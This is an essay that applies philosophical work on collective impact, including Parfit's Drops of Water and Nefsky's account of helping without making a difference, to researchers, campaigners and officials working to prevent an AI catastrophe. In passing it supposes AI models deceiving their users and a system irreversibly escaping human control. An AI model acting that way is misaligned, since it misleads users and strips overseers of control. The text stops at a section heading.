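# Helping to prevent an AI catastrophe when no single contribution decides the outcome

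## The thought that one person's contribution makes no difference

Many outcomes, such as climate change and election results, come from a large number of people acting in the same way, though no single car journey or vote seems to make a difference. Moral philosophers ask what reason anyone has to do their share in such cases. Julia Nefsky (2023) calls this the problem of collective impact in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*. People who could help to prevent an AI catastrophe face the same problem. An AI catastrophe here means harm on the scale of mass death or a permanent loss of human control, caused by AI systems.

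Suppose a researcher works at a company that trains large AI models, and her job is to make the next model more capable. She suspects that such models may one day do enormous harm, but she stays because she thinks a colleague or a rival company would build the same system without her. She concludes that her work does no harm. Another researcher studies how to keep such models under human control. He has published a few papers, but he doubts that any of them will decide whether a catastrophe happens, and he sometimes wonders why he bothers. Both assume that the outcome will be the same with or without their work, which leads him to conclude that his does no good.

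People do reason in both of these ways. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of today's AI, told the New York Times in 2023 that he regretted his life's work and consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have", as Fortune (2023) reported. On the safety side, the forum post *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* describes a view as fairly common among alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend. On this view, AI companies would in any case align their models on tasks that humans can check, because they need to do so to get useful work out of them. Anyone who accepts this will see less value in doing that work themselves.

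People do three kinds of work to prevent an AI catastrophe. Technical researchers look for ways to understand and control AI systems. One current approach is to have AI systems do part of this research, which the same post described as the main plan of OpenAI's alignment team and part of Anthropic's. Advocates try to persuade the public and politicians. The campaign group PauseAI, for example, organises protests for an international halt to the training of the most powerful models. People in governance write and enforce rules, as the European Commission's AI Office does when it supervises developers whose models pose what the EU's AI Act calls systemic risks. Protests are closest to the philosophers' examples, since thousands of people do much the same thing at once. Researchers do different things, and a single person may write a clause in a regulation, but each of them can still doubt that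 the outcome depends on their contribution.

### Drops of Water

The standard example grew out of a story in Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish edition of his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch. Each lunch is a bowl of a hundred beans, and nobody can notice the loss of one bean. A week later the bandits return with moral scruples, and each takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go as hungry as before, yet no bandit has done any villager a noticeable harm. Glover takes the story to show that each such act carries a fraction of the harm, so if a hundred acts like mine add up to a noticeable harm, I have caused a hundredth of it.

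Derek Parfit, a British moral philosopher, replaced the thieves with donors in a case he called the Donor's Paradox (Parfit 1981, in *Correspondence*). Wounded men lie in a desert, and each of us has a pint of water. If we carry our pints out separately, much of the water evaporates. If we pour them into one water-cart, none does, and every man gets more to drink. But each donor then gives each man only a drop, so each gift looks wasted even though pooling the water helps the men more.

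In the case Parfit (1984) named the Drops of Water, each of a thousand donors gives each of a thousand wounded men an extra thousandth of a pint of water. Parfit stipulates that the water relieves thirst but doesn't affect the men's health, so an unfelt drop can't do hidden good. Because a man could tell a thousandth of a pint from no water at all, Parfit also supposes that a hundred donors have already poured, so each man will drink at least a tenth of a pint. He assumes that a man could not notice a thousandth more, and adds that anyone who disagrees can raise the number of men and donors until they agree.

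Nefsky's version raises the numbers to ten thousand men suffering from intensely painful thirst and ten thousand people near the desert with a pint of water each. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping* and Barnett's *No Free Lunch* also use this version. The cart shares the water equally among the men, who get relief if most or all of the pints go in. One pint gives each man a ten-thousandth of a pint, which is about a twentieth of a millilitre, or one drop.

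The pint changes the amount of water in the cart, but it does not seem to change how any man feels. Nefsky, using terms from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, calls the water the "underlying dimension" and the suffering the outcome of moral concern. The safety researcher is in a similar position. His paper clearly adds to what people know about controlling AI systems, but he doubts whether that addition affects the outcome he cares about.

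### The argument in steps

Written out, the donor's reasoning runs as follows.

1. The men's thirst will be the same whether or not I add my pint.
2. If the outcome will be the same either way, then adding my pint does nothing useful toward it.
3. If adding my pint does nothing useful toward the outcome, then the outcome gives me no reason to add it.
4. So the outcome gives me no reason to add my pint.

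If every donor reasons like this, the cart stays empty and the men go on suffering, so hardly anyone leaves the argument unchallenged. The conclusion covers only reasons that come from the outcome. A donor might still pour water to please a friend, and a safety researcher might still work because they enjoy the mathematics, but neither motive is about relieving thirst or preventing a catastrophe.

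Each of the first three steps has its critics. Kagan and others reject step 1 because they think every act has some chance of tipping the result, and that this chance is enough to give a reason to act. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, calls this strategy denying the description. Others accept that the act is useless toward the outcome but reject step 3, and look for a reason elsewhere, for instance in taking part in what the group does. Nefsky doubts that this can work alone, because it is hard to see why pouring should count as doing my part if it does nothing for the project.

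The case for joining prevention work without expecting to decide the outcome depends on whether step 2 is true. Most people accept step 2 without noticing that it is a separate claim. In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky argues that it is false, and that an act can make progress toward an outcome even when the outcome would have been the same without it.

Step 2 is sensible, though. Parfit imagines that I can save either J's life or K's arm. If I don't save J, someone else certainly will, but nobody else can save K's arm. Parfit says that I ought to save the arm, even though saving a life sounds like the greater benefit, because saving the arm leaves people better off. A safety researcher rightly reasons the same way when he leaves a crowded problem to competent colleagues and takes up a neglected one. The no-difference argument applies the same test to a case where the result is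 terrible if everyone leaves the work to others.

Step 1 also rests on different grounds in different cases, and Glover drew a distinction that matters for AI. An election has what he called an absolute threshold. Against a rival with 1,000 votes, a candidate with 999 loses and one with 1,001 wins, and a vote that does not tip the balance has no effect on who wins. Other harms grow by real amounts that are too small to notice. Someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage, for example, might prolong everyone's blackout by a hundredth of a second. Drops of Water is a case of this second kind. Whether an AI catastrophe happens looks more like the election, except that nobody knows where the threshold is or how close the world is to it, and a catastrophe that does happen could still be larger or smaller. So the safety researcher can say that his papers very probably will not be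 decisive, but not that they certainly change nothing. How much a small chance of being decisive is worth depends on its size and on the stakes.

### Cause, difference and help

Part of the puzzle comes from confusing three ways an act can relate to an outcome. Gunnemyr (2021), in *Reasons, Blame, and Collective Harms*, asks whether you have a reason not to take a shortcut across a beautiful lawn that will be ruined if enough people cross it. You seem to have one because your steps contribute to the damage, but you also seem to lack one because the lawn will look the same whether or not you cross it.

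An act can be part of the cause of an outcome without making a difference to it. In Parfit's simplest case, X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each gunman helped cause the death, but the man would have died even if that gunman had not fired. In another of Parfit's cases, five people stand on a platform to save a hundred miners, when four would have been enough. Philosophers call such outcomes overdetermined because they have more contributors than were needed.

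*Relevance without Minimality* defines contributing in a way that fits these cases. An act contributes to an outcome if some set of acts that were actually performed is enough for the outcome with that act but not without it. Any four of the five rescuers are enough and any three are not, so each of the five contributes, even though the miners would have lived if any one of them had not helped. The case of the thirsty men is harder. If adding one pint never turns unrelieved thirst into relieved thirst, then removing one pint never makes a set that is enough for relief fall short, so the definition does not count any pint as a contribution to relief. Yet it is hard to deny that the water relieved the men, or that each pint was part of the water.

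Making a difference requires more than contributing. An act makes a difference if the outcome would have been different without it. A person is pivotal if, given what everyone else does, their act determines whether the outcome occurs. If four rescuers are enough, a fifth is not pivotal while the other four are on the platform, but becomes pivotal if one of them steps off.

Helping, in Nefsky's sense, lies between the two. Someone who helps makes a causal contribution that is not superfluous. On her view this means, roughly, that when he acts, the outcome might still fail to come about, partly for lack of acts like his. Fanciullo retells Nefsky's example of an act that is part of the cause but does not help. A driver sees that her parking meter is paid until six o'clock, knows that parking is free after six, and puts in another coin. The police come by, see a time later than six on the meter,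 and leave no ticket. Her coin is part of what caused them not to ticket her, but it was superfluous, since she was never going to get a ticket for lack of money in the meter.

Nefsky thinks that ordinary people already have the idea of helping without making a difference, even if they could not define it. Writing before the 2016 American election, she described people who would vote for Hillary Clinton because they thought a vote did something, small but real, toward getting her elected, even though they did not imagine their ballot breaking a tie. When someone points out to such a voter that the result will be the same without her vote, she tends to fall back on duty or on expressing support. Nefsky thinks the voter is then giving up a thought that was right. The evidence is thin, since it is Nefsky's own guess about what voters think, but it does make it plausible that step 2 is an assumption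 people can drop. Fanciullo doubts that helping in this sense gives anyone a reason to act.

### A reason and an obligation

The argument's conclusion is that I have no reason to act, which is much stronger than the conclusion that I have no obligation to act. A reason counts in favour of doing something, but other considerations can outweigh it. If I have an obligation to do something, I do wrong by not doing it, at least if I have no good excuse. For example, I may have a reason to give a stranger my umbrella but no obligation to.

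Nefsky points out that the no-difference claim threatens both the reason to help and the duty to help, and that proving the reason does not prove the duty. Walsh accepts that individuals can make a contribution that is not superfluous, but denies that this obliges them to change their behaviour and argues that the collective is responsible for reducing the harm. Nefsky takes a middle course and borrows from Kant the idea of an imperfect duty, which a person meets by doing enough over time. On this account, people who can help to slow climate change ought to refrain from driving and flying enough of the time, but a particular Sunday drive need not be wrong.

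Applied to AI, a duty of this kind would leave a researcher free to turn down any particular safety project. It would be harder for him to justify turning down all of them for a whole career if he had the skills and circumstances to take one on. But showing that prevention work can help establishes only that there is some reason to join it, and further argument is needed to show that there is a duty.

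### Open and closed cases

A case is open if the outcome still depends on what people do from now on, and closed if it doesn't. Nefsky illustrates a closed case by adding a machine to Drops of Water. Once everyone who wants to pour has poured, the machine, which never fails, fills the cart to the top. The men will get full relief even if nobody gives a drop, so the reason to give is much weaker, if there is one at all.

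The no-difference reasoning looks sound in closed cases, where everyone else is certain to bring about a harm whatever I do. As *When Is Inefficacy Objectionable* (2020) puts it, there is then no point in "delusional attempts to 'cooperate'", and the fault lies with the people who do the harm. Some philosophers still see something wrong with joining in. Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist offered a job in chemical weapons research that another candidate will take if he refuses. Many people think that George has a strong moral reason to refuse. Nefsky agrees that this needs explaining, but she treats being a cause of harm that will come anyway as a separate problem from that of the thirsty men.

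If the capabilities researcher is right that the system would be built just as soon without her, she is in George's position. But her premise is more doubtful than people usually assume. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) argues that if someone else will do the job whenever she refuses, then by the same logic she will do it whenever everyone else refuses. Few people would accept that reasoning from an employer who wanted them to build a nuclear bomb. According to the *Primer*, the true claim is that someone else *might* do the job. The replacement may be hard to find, slow to start or less skilled. Glover adds that a scientist who refuses on principle can take up more useful work and may make the field a little less respectable among colleagues, though he grants that for an obscure scientist with a family to feed, these effects could be too small to settle the matter.

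The safety researcher's premise is weaker than hers. He claims that his papers will not decide the outcome, which could be true even if the outcome is still undecided. He would be in a closed case only if a catastrophe were already certain, or already ruled out, whatever anyone did next.

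## When a contribution helps without making a difference

If step 2 of the no-difference argument is true, the goal of preventing a catastrophe gives a safety researcher no reason to write papers that he is sure won't be decisive. Nefsky rejects step 2. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), she explains when an act can help to bring about an outcome that would have happened without it.

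Nefsky reaches this position by elimination. She thinks that some acts have no chance of making a difference, and that for others the chance is so small that for practical purposes they won't make one. She also doubts that reasons unconnected with the outcome can answer the argument alone, so she has to show that pouring a pint can be useful without making a difference. Readers who agree with Kagan that small chances are enough have less reason to accept her account, though it could still be true.

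Nefsky's doctoral thesis, *The Morality of Collective Harm*, had already identified step 2 as the mistake. The step is plausible because acts that make no difference usually are useless, ordinarily because the outcome is already settled, as when someone posts a second copy of a letter that has arrived. Drops of Water is unusual because the outcome is still open while the donors are deciding, yet no single pint seems to change how any man feels.

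### The conditions for helping

Let X-ing be a type of act, such as pouring water into the cart, and let Y be an outcome, such as relief for the thirsty men. Nefsky's definition, as Fanciullo restates it, applies when your act of X-ing could be part of what causes Y. In that case, your act is non-superfluous, and so could help to bring about Y, if and only if, when you act, Y might still fail to come about at least partly because of a lack of X-ing.

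This test contains three conditions, and all of them must hold at the time you act:

1. Y may occur.
2. Y may fail to occur.
3. Y may fail to occur at least partly because there are not enough acts of X-ing.

In Drops of Water, a donor who pours while others are still deciding meets all of these conditions. The men may or may not get relief, and if they don't, part of the reason will be that too little water was poured.

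A driver who puts an unnecessary coin in a parking meter does not help herself avoid a ticket, even though the coin is part of the cause if she avoids one. She may still get a ticket, since, as Fanciullo notes, she could have parked over the line or too far from the kerb. But she cannot get one for lack of money in the meter, so her coin is superfluous. This is why Nefsky requires more than an uncertain outcome. If uncertainty were enough, the coin would count as help, but it does nothing about the remaining risk of a ticket for bad parking.

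In Certain Water, the version of the story with an infallible machine that tops up the cart, the men were never going to stay thirsty. The second condition therefore fails, and no pint could help, even though the men drink the donors' pints.

The condition that Y may occur rules out the opposite situation. If all the other donors have gone home with their water, the men will stay thirsty because there is too little water, but one person's pint is useless because relief is no longer possible. The possibility must also be a real one. Nefsky makes this point against the philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren, who think that people can have a reason to act as members of a merely possible group. On that view, she replies, she would have a moral reason not to walk down a quiet street near her home, because if everyone in the city walked down it at once, the crowd would crush people. It is implausible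 that she has such a reason when no crowd is coming.

It must also be possible for Y to come about through acts of X-ing, though there may be other ways. Pouring can still help if rain might also relieve the men, as long as nobody can count on the rain. Other things may be in short supply too, since a lack of X-ing only has to be part of the reason Y might fail to come about. The cart needs a driver as well as water, but the water is still needed. This matters for AI because several things could avert a catastrophe, including research, laws, cautious companies and slow technical progress, and most of these depend on one another.

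An act can help without making a difference only while something else that matters is undecided, usually what other people will do. Suppose you are the last donor, you can see into the cart, and you know that nothing else will affect the men. If the cart holds 9,999 pints, they will get their relief without you, and if it holds ten, they won't get it even with you. At any level in between, their condition without your pint is already fixed, so your pint can help only if it makes a difference. An hour earlier, when other people had yet to choose, the same pint could have helped without making one. A donor's reason to give can therefore vanish because of his place in the queue. People think the same way about ordinary appeals, and few would send money to one they knew had closed. A safety researcher is rarely in the last donor's position, because other people will go on making decisions about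 AI for years after his paper appears.

### Progress when the effort fails

An act that could help may not end up helping. If only two thousand donors pour and the men get no relief, none of those donors helped to relieve them. They still had a reason to pour. On Nefsky's view, that reason depends on what the act could contribute when the donor chose, and what other donors do later does not remove it. She adds that each donor made progress toward relieving the men, because each pint brought every man one drop closer to the water he needed.

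A researcher could therefore have had good reason to work on AI safety even if a catastrophe happens anyway. If no catastrophe happens, that alone would not prove the work helped, since AI might never have been dangerous enough to cause one, or something unrelated to the work might have prevented it.

Adding to a total makes progress toward a goal only if the rest of what is needed might still arrive. Nefsky describes two starving hikers who reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. Ten dollars buys two bars, and the remaining two dollars buy nothing. If someone adds an eleventh dollar when nobody has any more money to put in, the hikers are no closer to a third bar, but it does make progress if a friend is still searching her rucksack for another dollar.

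One reason to call a single pint useful, even if no man feels better because of it, is that the relief must come from somewhere. If everyone pours, the men recover because of the water, and the cart contains only the donors' pints. The pints are all alike, so it seems that either each of them did something useful or none did, and it is hard to believe that none did. A critic can reply that only the whole cartload is useful, as a choir can be loud although no singer in it is. A donor would then have contributed to something useful without having done anything useful himself. Nefsky's definition does not refute this critic, but it lets people who hold the ordinary view that a vote does something for a candidate keep that view without having to believe that every useless coin helps too.

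Her definition also doesn't mention thresholds. It applies in the same way to an election, where one vote could in principle decide the result, and to Drops of Water, where perhaps no pint could. In this respect it covers more cases than an argument from the chance of being decisive, which doesn't apply when there is no such chance.

### How strong the reason is

Nye (2024) observes that philosophers who write about collective action have focused almost exclusively on why people have any reason or duty to contribute. Someone deciding whether to leave a good job for safety research also needs to know how strong the reason is. Nefsky wants it to be strong enough that a little extra pleasure or convenience does not easily outweigh it. In the 2017 paper, she says its strength depends on how much is at stake, how large a causal contribution the act could make, and how far the outcome is still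 undecided.

The stakes are the simplest factor to apply. A donor has more reason to pour water for men in agony than for men who are slightly thirsty. An AI catastrophe would be about as bad as an outcome can be, so the stakes strengthen the reason for all prevention work, but they don't help anyone choose between kinds of prevention work.

Contributions vary in size. Someone who pours a full pint contributes more than someone who pours half a pint. If only a thousand people donated water for the same ten thousand men, each pint would be a thousandth of the total instead of a ten-thousandth. Prevention work has no known total, like the water in the cart, against which to measure each contribution. It is reasonable to think that a researcher who spends ten years on methods for controlling AI systems contributes more than someone who signs a petition about them, but a petition that thousands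 sign might do more than a research programme that nobody uses.

An outcome is most up in the air when its chances are about even, and Nefsky thinks the reason to act weakens as success or failure becomes nearly certain. If hardly any of the other donors are likely to pour, or a reliable rescue team is already on its way to the men, your pint could still help, so you have a reason to give it. But it probably won't help, so the reason is weaker than it would be if the men had an even chance.

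There is a case for treating the two ends differently, and Nefsky allows that this factor needs more discussion. If relief is nearly certain because a rescue team is coming, your pint will probably do nothing. But if it is nearly certain because almost everyone is going to pour, a pint you pour before the outcome is assured will very likely help relieve the men. If the reason to contribute grew stronger with the chance of helping, people would have more reason to join an effort as their help became less likely to be needed.

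This is hard to reconcile with the judgement that a researcher should leave a crowded problem to his competent colleagues and work on a neglected one. Nefsky could say that the researcher has a strong reason to help on the crowded problem and a stronger one to help on the neglected problem, where his contribution would be larger. But then the size of a contribution has to depend partly on how much others are already doing. That is more plausible for research, where the tenth team to study a question usually finds less than the first, than for water, where every pint adds the same amount to the cart.

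Nefsky's account also does not specify how to weigh its three factors against each other. In the case of an AI catastrophe, the huge stakes strengthen the reason to help, while the very small size of most people's contributions weakens it. Calculations of expected difference involve a similar conflict between the stakes and the chance of changing the outcome, and critics have argued that a helping reason can likewise shrink to almost nothing.

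### What the contributor knows

People who work on AI risk do not know whether the conditions for helping hold. Nefsky deals with ignorance by separating objective reasons, which depend on the facts, from subjective reasons, which depend on the facts as they appear to the person acting. A donor who has never heard of the machine in Certain Water has no objective reason of the helping kind to pour, because his pint is superfluous. He does have a subjective reason, since as far as he knows the men will suffer if too few people give. Conversely, if a practical joker persuades a donor that there is a machine when there isn't one, the donor has an objective reason to pour but no subjective one.

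We would not criticise the donor who pours into a cart that would have been full anyway, and we might pity the one who was tricked. Someone whose work on AI safety turns out to be unnecessary, because the danger was never real, is like the donor who had not heard of the machine, since both acted sensibly given the evidence they had.

Ignorance alone can't give someone a subjective reason to act, though. If it could, people could give themselves reasons by avoiding evidence, and someone who had never read anything about AI would have as much reason to campaign about it as someone who had studied the risks for years. More plausibly, a person needs some positive grounds for thinking that this type of act could help, though these can be modest. For example, a researcher might have read that a company used earlier work like his to find a fault in one of its models. If he later learns that no company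 has ever done so, his subjective reason weakens.

Nefsky's conditions also depend on what "possible" means. If the laws of nature fix the whole future, only one outcome is possible in the strictest sense, and no act would meet her conditions. Her account needs a looser sense, in which relief for the men is open because it depends on what the donors choose, even if a perfect observer could predict their choices. The outcome in Certain Water is still closed in this sense, because the men get their relief whatever the donors choose.

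### A researcher, a campaigner and an official

To apply the account to prevention work, we can take Y to be the absence of an AI catastrophe over the coming decades. Either of two facts would make everyone's prevention work superfluous with respect to Y. One is that a catastrophe was never going to happen, perhaps because no one will build systems powerful enough to cause one, or because such systems will stay under control without any special effort. This would be like Certain Water. The other is that nobody can avert a catastrophe any more, for example because a system has already irreversibly escaped human control. The people working on prevention would then be like the donor who stays after everyone else has taken their water home. They could perhaps help toward a lesser outcome, such as fewer deaths, if that were still possible.

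Suppose that neither is the case. Whether a particular person can help then depends on facts about the type of work.

The alignment researcher is developing a way to detect when a model is deceiving its users. Here, X is this kind of research. It could be part of what prevents a catastrophe if developers use the method to find a dangerous fault before they release a model. His work passes the test if a catastrophe might happen partly because people did too little of this research.

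It fails if companies will do all the necessary alignment research anyway, which some alignment researchers take seriously as a possibility. The researcher would then be in the same position as the driver at the parking meter. A catastrophe could still happen, for instance if someone used a well-behaved model to build a weapon, but not because too little alignment research had been done. His work would also be superfluous if no developer would ever use it, or if no amount of research could solve the problem before dangerous systems arrive.

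The result depends a lot on how broadly he describes X. There might be too little alignment research overall while his own area has more people than it can use. His paper meets Nefsky's definition if he counts it as alignment research, but may not if he counts it as the fortieth paper on one technique. The definition has no rule for choosing the description, and critics have challenged Nefsky on this. In practice, the researcher can still ask whether more papers like the one he is about to write could be part of what keeps people safe.

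The campaigner's contribution, X, is protesting for an international halt to the training of the most powerful models. The intermediate outcome is that governments agree to a halt. She can help to prevent a catastrophe in this way only if protests could help to bring about a halt and a halt could help to prevent the catastrophe. Her protest would be superfluous to bringing about a halt if governments had already firmly decided on one, or if no number of protesters could persuade them to agree to one. If a halt would not reduce the danger, perhaps because the dangerous models already exist, the protests could bring one about without helping to prevent a catastrophe.

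Even if X does not help toward Y by this route, it may help by another. Protests that never lead to a halt might still lead to rules less strict than a halt, or make companies more careful. X could then help toward Y without helping toward the campaign's stated goal.

Nefsky points out that someone who merely wants to express solidarity with the thirsty men in Drops of Water could hold up a banner instead of giving water, but that would do nothing for their thirst. The campaigner's case differs here too. Holding up a banner at a protest can itself be the contribution, since numbers and visibility may be what moves a government. But if she is convinced that no government will ever listen, and sees no other effect the protest could have, then expressing solidarity is the only reason she has left to take part.

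The policy official works at the European Commission's AI Office. Her contribution, X, is supervising the developers of the most powerful models, for example by asking how they test them and insisting that they fix the problems the tests reveal. Many donors give pints of water, but only a few people do her job, so she may well be pivotal for some things. Perhaps a developer runs a particular safety test only because she demanded it. That would make her contribution larger than that of one protester among thousands.

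She could still be unable to make a difference to Y. Several safeguards might each be enough to catch a dangerous model, or the model might be safe with or without the test she demanded. On Nefsky's account, she can say that she made a difference to the test and could help to prevent a catastrophe, without claiming that the world's safety depended on her. Nefsky also holds that an act that makes a difference to an outcome helps to bring it about, so she can think of her work as help whether or not it makes a difference.

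Her work would be superfluous if every developer would take the same precautions without supervision. It would also be superfluous if the law covered none of the models that could cause a catastrophe, perhaps because their developers never offered them in Europe, and her office's decisions had no influence on those developers. Supervising the companies she can reach more closely would then do nothing to reduce the remaining danger.

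We need evidence to find out whether developers use outside research, whether protests have ever changed a government's policy on a technology, and whether companies would test their models without being told to. The example of the thirsty men can't settle these questions. Two people could both accept Nefsky's account and still disagree about whether the campaigner can help, because they disagree about politics.

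A person can have some reason to act even when the evidence is weak. Nefsky's conditions require only that certain things be possible, and someone who is unsure whether governments will listen to protesters can hardly rule out that they will. But if the conditions are this easy to meet, someone who learns that a piece of work meets them still knows very little about whether to do it. That depends mainly on how strong the reason is, which depends on the facts too. The official who finds out that one company already does everything she was about to demand should probably focus on a company that doesn't.

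## Objections from altered cases, and rival explanations

Nefsky's conditions give plausible answers for the thirsty men, the parking meter and Certain Water. Fanciullo tests them with versions of Drops of Water in which your pint and the odds of success stay the same and only the source of the other 9,999 pints changes. The source of the other contributions may change in AI safety too. Some companies plan to have AI systems do much of their alignment research, so a human researcher could find that most of the other contributors are machines.

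### Machines in place of donors

In One Mechanism, a single mechanism replaces the other donors. It will release either 9,999 pints into the cart or nothing, and you are as confident that it will release the pints as you were in Drops of Water that enough people would pour. Fanciullo suspects that most people will see no reason to add a pint. If the mechanism opens, the men will get relief without you, and if it stays shut, one pint shared among ten thousand men will do nothing for them.

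Yet Nefsky's three conditions seem to hold here too, since the men might stay thirsty partly because they lack water. So on her account, you appear to have as much reason to pour as you had among the other donors.

A defender can answer that her third condition concerns a lack of acts, and a mechanism does not act. Fanciullo replies with a case called 9,999 Mechanisms, in which each of 9,999 devices is as likely to release one pint as each donor was. The defender must hold that you have a good reason to pour alongside 9,999 people but no reason to pour alongside 9,999 devices with the same odds, although your pint does the same thing in both cases. Fanciullo admits that his sense that you can help is somewhat weaker with the devices, but he doesn't find it nearly weak enough to fit that verdict.

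Raised Stakes makes the verdict harder to accept. Everyone on earth except you is in the desert and will die without enough water. The supply contains a pint for each person, and you and each device hold an equal share. With eight billion people, your share would be about 800,000 pints, and pouring it all would still give each person only a drop. If only acts count, you have no reason to pour that comes from helping people, even when the human race is at stake.

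In Slips on Water, the other 9,999 are people again, but they do not care about the men and have no plan to give. They are standing on a slippery floor, and as each steps up to announce his refusal, he may fall and throw his pint into the cart, with the same odds as before. Falling over with a pint counts as an unintentional act of adding water, so Nefsky's conditions hold, and on her account you have the same reason to pour as in Drops of Water. Fanciullo finds it less clear that you should pour here than in Drops of Water, to about the same degree as with the devices. Her account therefore separates two cases that seem alike to him.

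Nefsky could require that the others' acts be intentional, which would remove your reason to pour in Slips on Water. Fanciullo objects that this gives the verdict without explaining it, because it is unclear why strangers' intentions should determine whether your pint is useful. He tentatively suggests that your reason depends on whether the others are willing to pour if enough people are willing. They may be in Drops of Water, but they are not in Slips on Water, and devices can't be willing to do anything.

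Nefsky's best reply is probably to count contributions from any source. You would then have a reason to pour alongside the devices and alongside the people on the slippery floor, which Fanciullo himself does not find absurd. Pouring does look pointless in One Mechanism, but a defender can say that relief there depends on one large release. If the men stay thirsty, it will be for lack of that release, and your pint cannot make up any part of it. With 9,999 devices, relief would come from many single pints, and yours could be one of them.

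This reply works only if the shortage is described as one of "pints" instead of "water", and, as with the alignment papers, Nefsky's definition doesn't settle which description is right. In her 2023 paper, however, she calls it an open question what exactly makes a contribution more than superfluous, and she allows that other accounts could explain how an act helps without making a difference. Fanciullo's cases may therefore refute her wording but not the idea that an act can help in this way.

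The cases also don't separate helping from making a difference very well. In One Mechanism the cart will end up nearly full or nearly empty, so your pint has no chance of making a difference. With 9,999 separate devices the total could fall anywhere, including near the point where relief begins, if there is one. In Raised Stakes people presumably differ in how little water they can survive on, and among eight billion of them a few might survive only because of one more drop. So someone who thinks only the chance of making a difference matters can explain why pouring seems pointless in One Mechanism and urgent in Raised Stakes.

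### AI systems as fellow contributors

Suppose AI systems come to write most of the papers on how to keep AI under control. If only acts count, whether the human researcher has a reason to contribute will depend on whether AI systems are agents, which philosophers dispute. That question seems irrelevant to his decision. If a catastrophe might happen partly because developers lack good ways of detecting deception, his detection method fills part of that gap whether the other contributors are people or programs.

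Intentions seem to matter even less in research than in the desert. An engineer may find a way to detect false statements only because she wants customers to trust a chatbot, and her discovery is as useful to safety as one made out of concern for humanity. If most advances in alignment happened this way, the field would resemble Slips on Water, and few people would conclude that contributing to it deliberately was pointless.

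Automation could weaken the researcher's reason in other ways. If AI systems produce a thousand useful results for each of his, his share of the total shrinks, as a donor's does when more donors arrive. And if one system will either work out how to control its successors or fail completely, regardless of what he publishes, he is in the same position as the donor in One Mechanism.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because nobody in the desert can affect whether the mechanism opens, whereas people choose which problems an AI system works on and check its results. A researcher who does this checking affects both whether the water comes and whether it is fit to drink. He would then need to ask whether a catastrophe might happen for lack of human checking, which is a separate question from whether the world needs more papers.

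### Whether the reason is strong enough

A critic can also turn on Nefsky the standards by which she judges other accounts. Her objections to them suggest that a general solution must meet three:

1. Weightiness: the reason should be strong enough to beat a small gain in pleasure or convenience.
2. Generalisability: people should have such a reason in all the collective impact cases that concern us, including voting, eating meat, causing emissions and giving to charity.
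3. Connectedness: it should be a reason to do the specific kind of act that would bring about the outcome if enough people did it.

According to this criticism, the helping account meets none of these requirements. It fails on both weightiness and generalisability because it may supply a strong reason in Drops of Water but only a weak one in more complicated cases.

Suppose someone stops buying chicken in the hope of closing factory farms. A law could close the farms without any help from shoppers. Even if shoppers were the main cause, the producers would also have to fail to find new markets or cheaper methods. Enough shoppers are also unlikely to join in soon. The shopper's reason then rests on a small chance of making a small contribution. Nefsky herself objected to calculations of expected difference because a tiny chance of a large effect, or a fair chance of a tiny one, can give a reason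 that is too easily outweighed. The problem is hard to see in Drops of Water because almost nothing matters there except how much people pour.

Nefsky could answer that we have a substantial reason by default to do any act that is not superfluous, since it makes actual progress whatever happens later. But her rivals could likewise claim that any chance of making a difference, however small, gives a strong reason, and that each act makes progress by raising the odds. It's hard to see why size should affect the strength of their reasons but not of hers.

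This objection applies less to prevention work than to shopping. A shopper's contribution looks small because laws and new technology do so much more, but policy officials work on the laws and alignment researchers work on the technology. Each may still contribute only a little, but to the things most likely to bring change. The objection also concerns choices made at a single moment, whereas taking a safety job commits someone to years of work.

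However, weightiness is a low bar. A researcher who leaves a well-paid post or an activist who risks arrest may give up far more than a little convenience. The helping account can give each of them a reason that passes her test but is still too weak to justify the sacrifice. They need some idea of how much their work would contribute, which they cannot get from the fact that it could help.

### Which acts are of the same kind

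Connectedness raises a different difficulty, which is how to describe the type of act there might be too few of. "Pouring a pint" is too narrow, since pouring nine-tenths of a pint is surely the same sort of act. If every amount were its own type, there would be an enormous number of types. "Pouring water" is too broad, because it includes pouring a single drop. If each of the ten thousand donors poured one drop, the cart would hold about a pint, and each man would get one drop. A reason to pour water is therefore partly a reason to do something that would leave the men thirsty even if everyone did it.

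Nefsky answers this in a note to her 2023 paper, where she says that a view can be adequate even if it gives people some reason to add a single molecule, so long as it gives them a substantially stronger reason to add a pint. Her account can meet that requirement, because a larger contribution gives a stronger reason. It still doesn't identify which contributions are large enough, but a donor who knows that a pint is much better than a drop hardly needs more guidance.

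Political acts are harder to sort because they don't all add to one quantity, as the water in the cart does. Suppose a legislature is about to vote on a bill requiring safety tests for the most powerful AI models. A supporter could sign an open letter that already has 50,000 names, join a march, or call her representative, who is undecided.

Suppose she treats each of these as its own type. The bill is unlikely to fail because it lacks a 50,001st signature, so signing may be superfluous. It might fail partly because the march was too small to attract attention, so marching could help. If hardly anyone has called the representative, the bill might well fail partly for lack of calls, so she has the strongest case for calling.

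Now suppose she describes all three acts as "showing support for the bill". The bill may fail because too few people showed support, so all three pass the test, and so does clicking "like" on a post about the bill. Signing now looks useful only because calls are scarce, although another signature would not reduce that shortage.

The parking meter case raises the same problem. If the relevant type of act is "putting money in the meter", the driver's coin is superfluous. If the type is "taking precautions against a ticket", the coin is not superfluous, because she may get a ticket for lack of another precaution, such as parking inside the lines. Nefsky's own verdict therefore depends on describing the act in a way that her definition doesn't require.

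A natural repair is to group acts by whether one can make up for a lack of another. If the representative's staff count messages of support from anywhere, a signature and a call belong together. But if she listens only to voters in her district, a signature from elsewhere can't replace a constituent's call. In either case, a march could help by prompting people to call who otherwise wouldn't, and then it should count as a way of getting calls made. This grouping depends on how legislators respond to pressure, which supporters may know very little about. It would at least stop someone from counting any gesture as help merely because the cause needs some kind of help, though.

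### Making an outcome more secure

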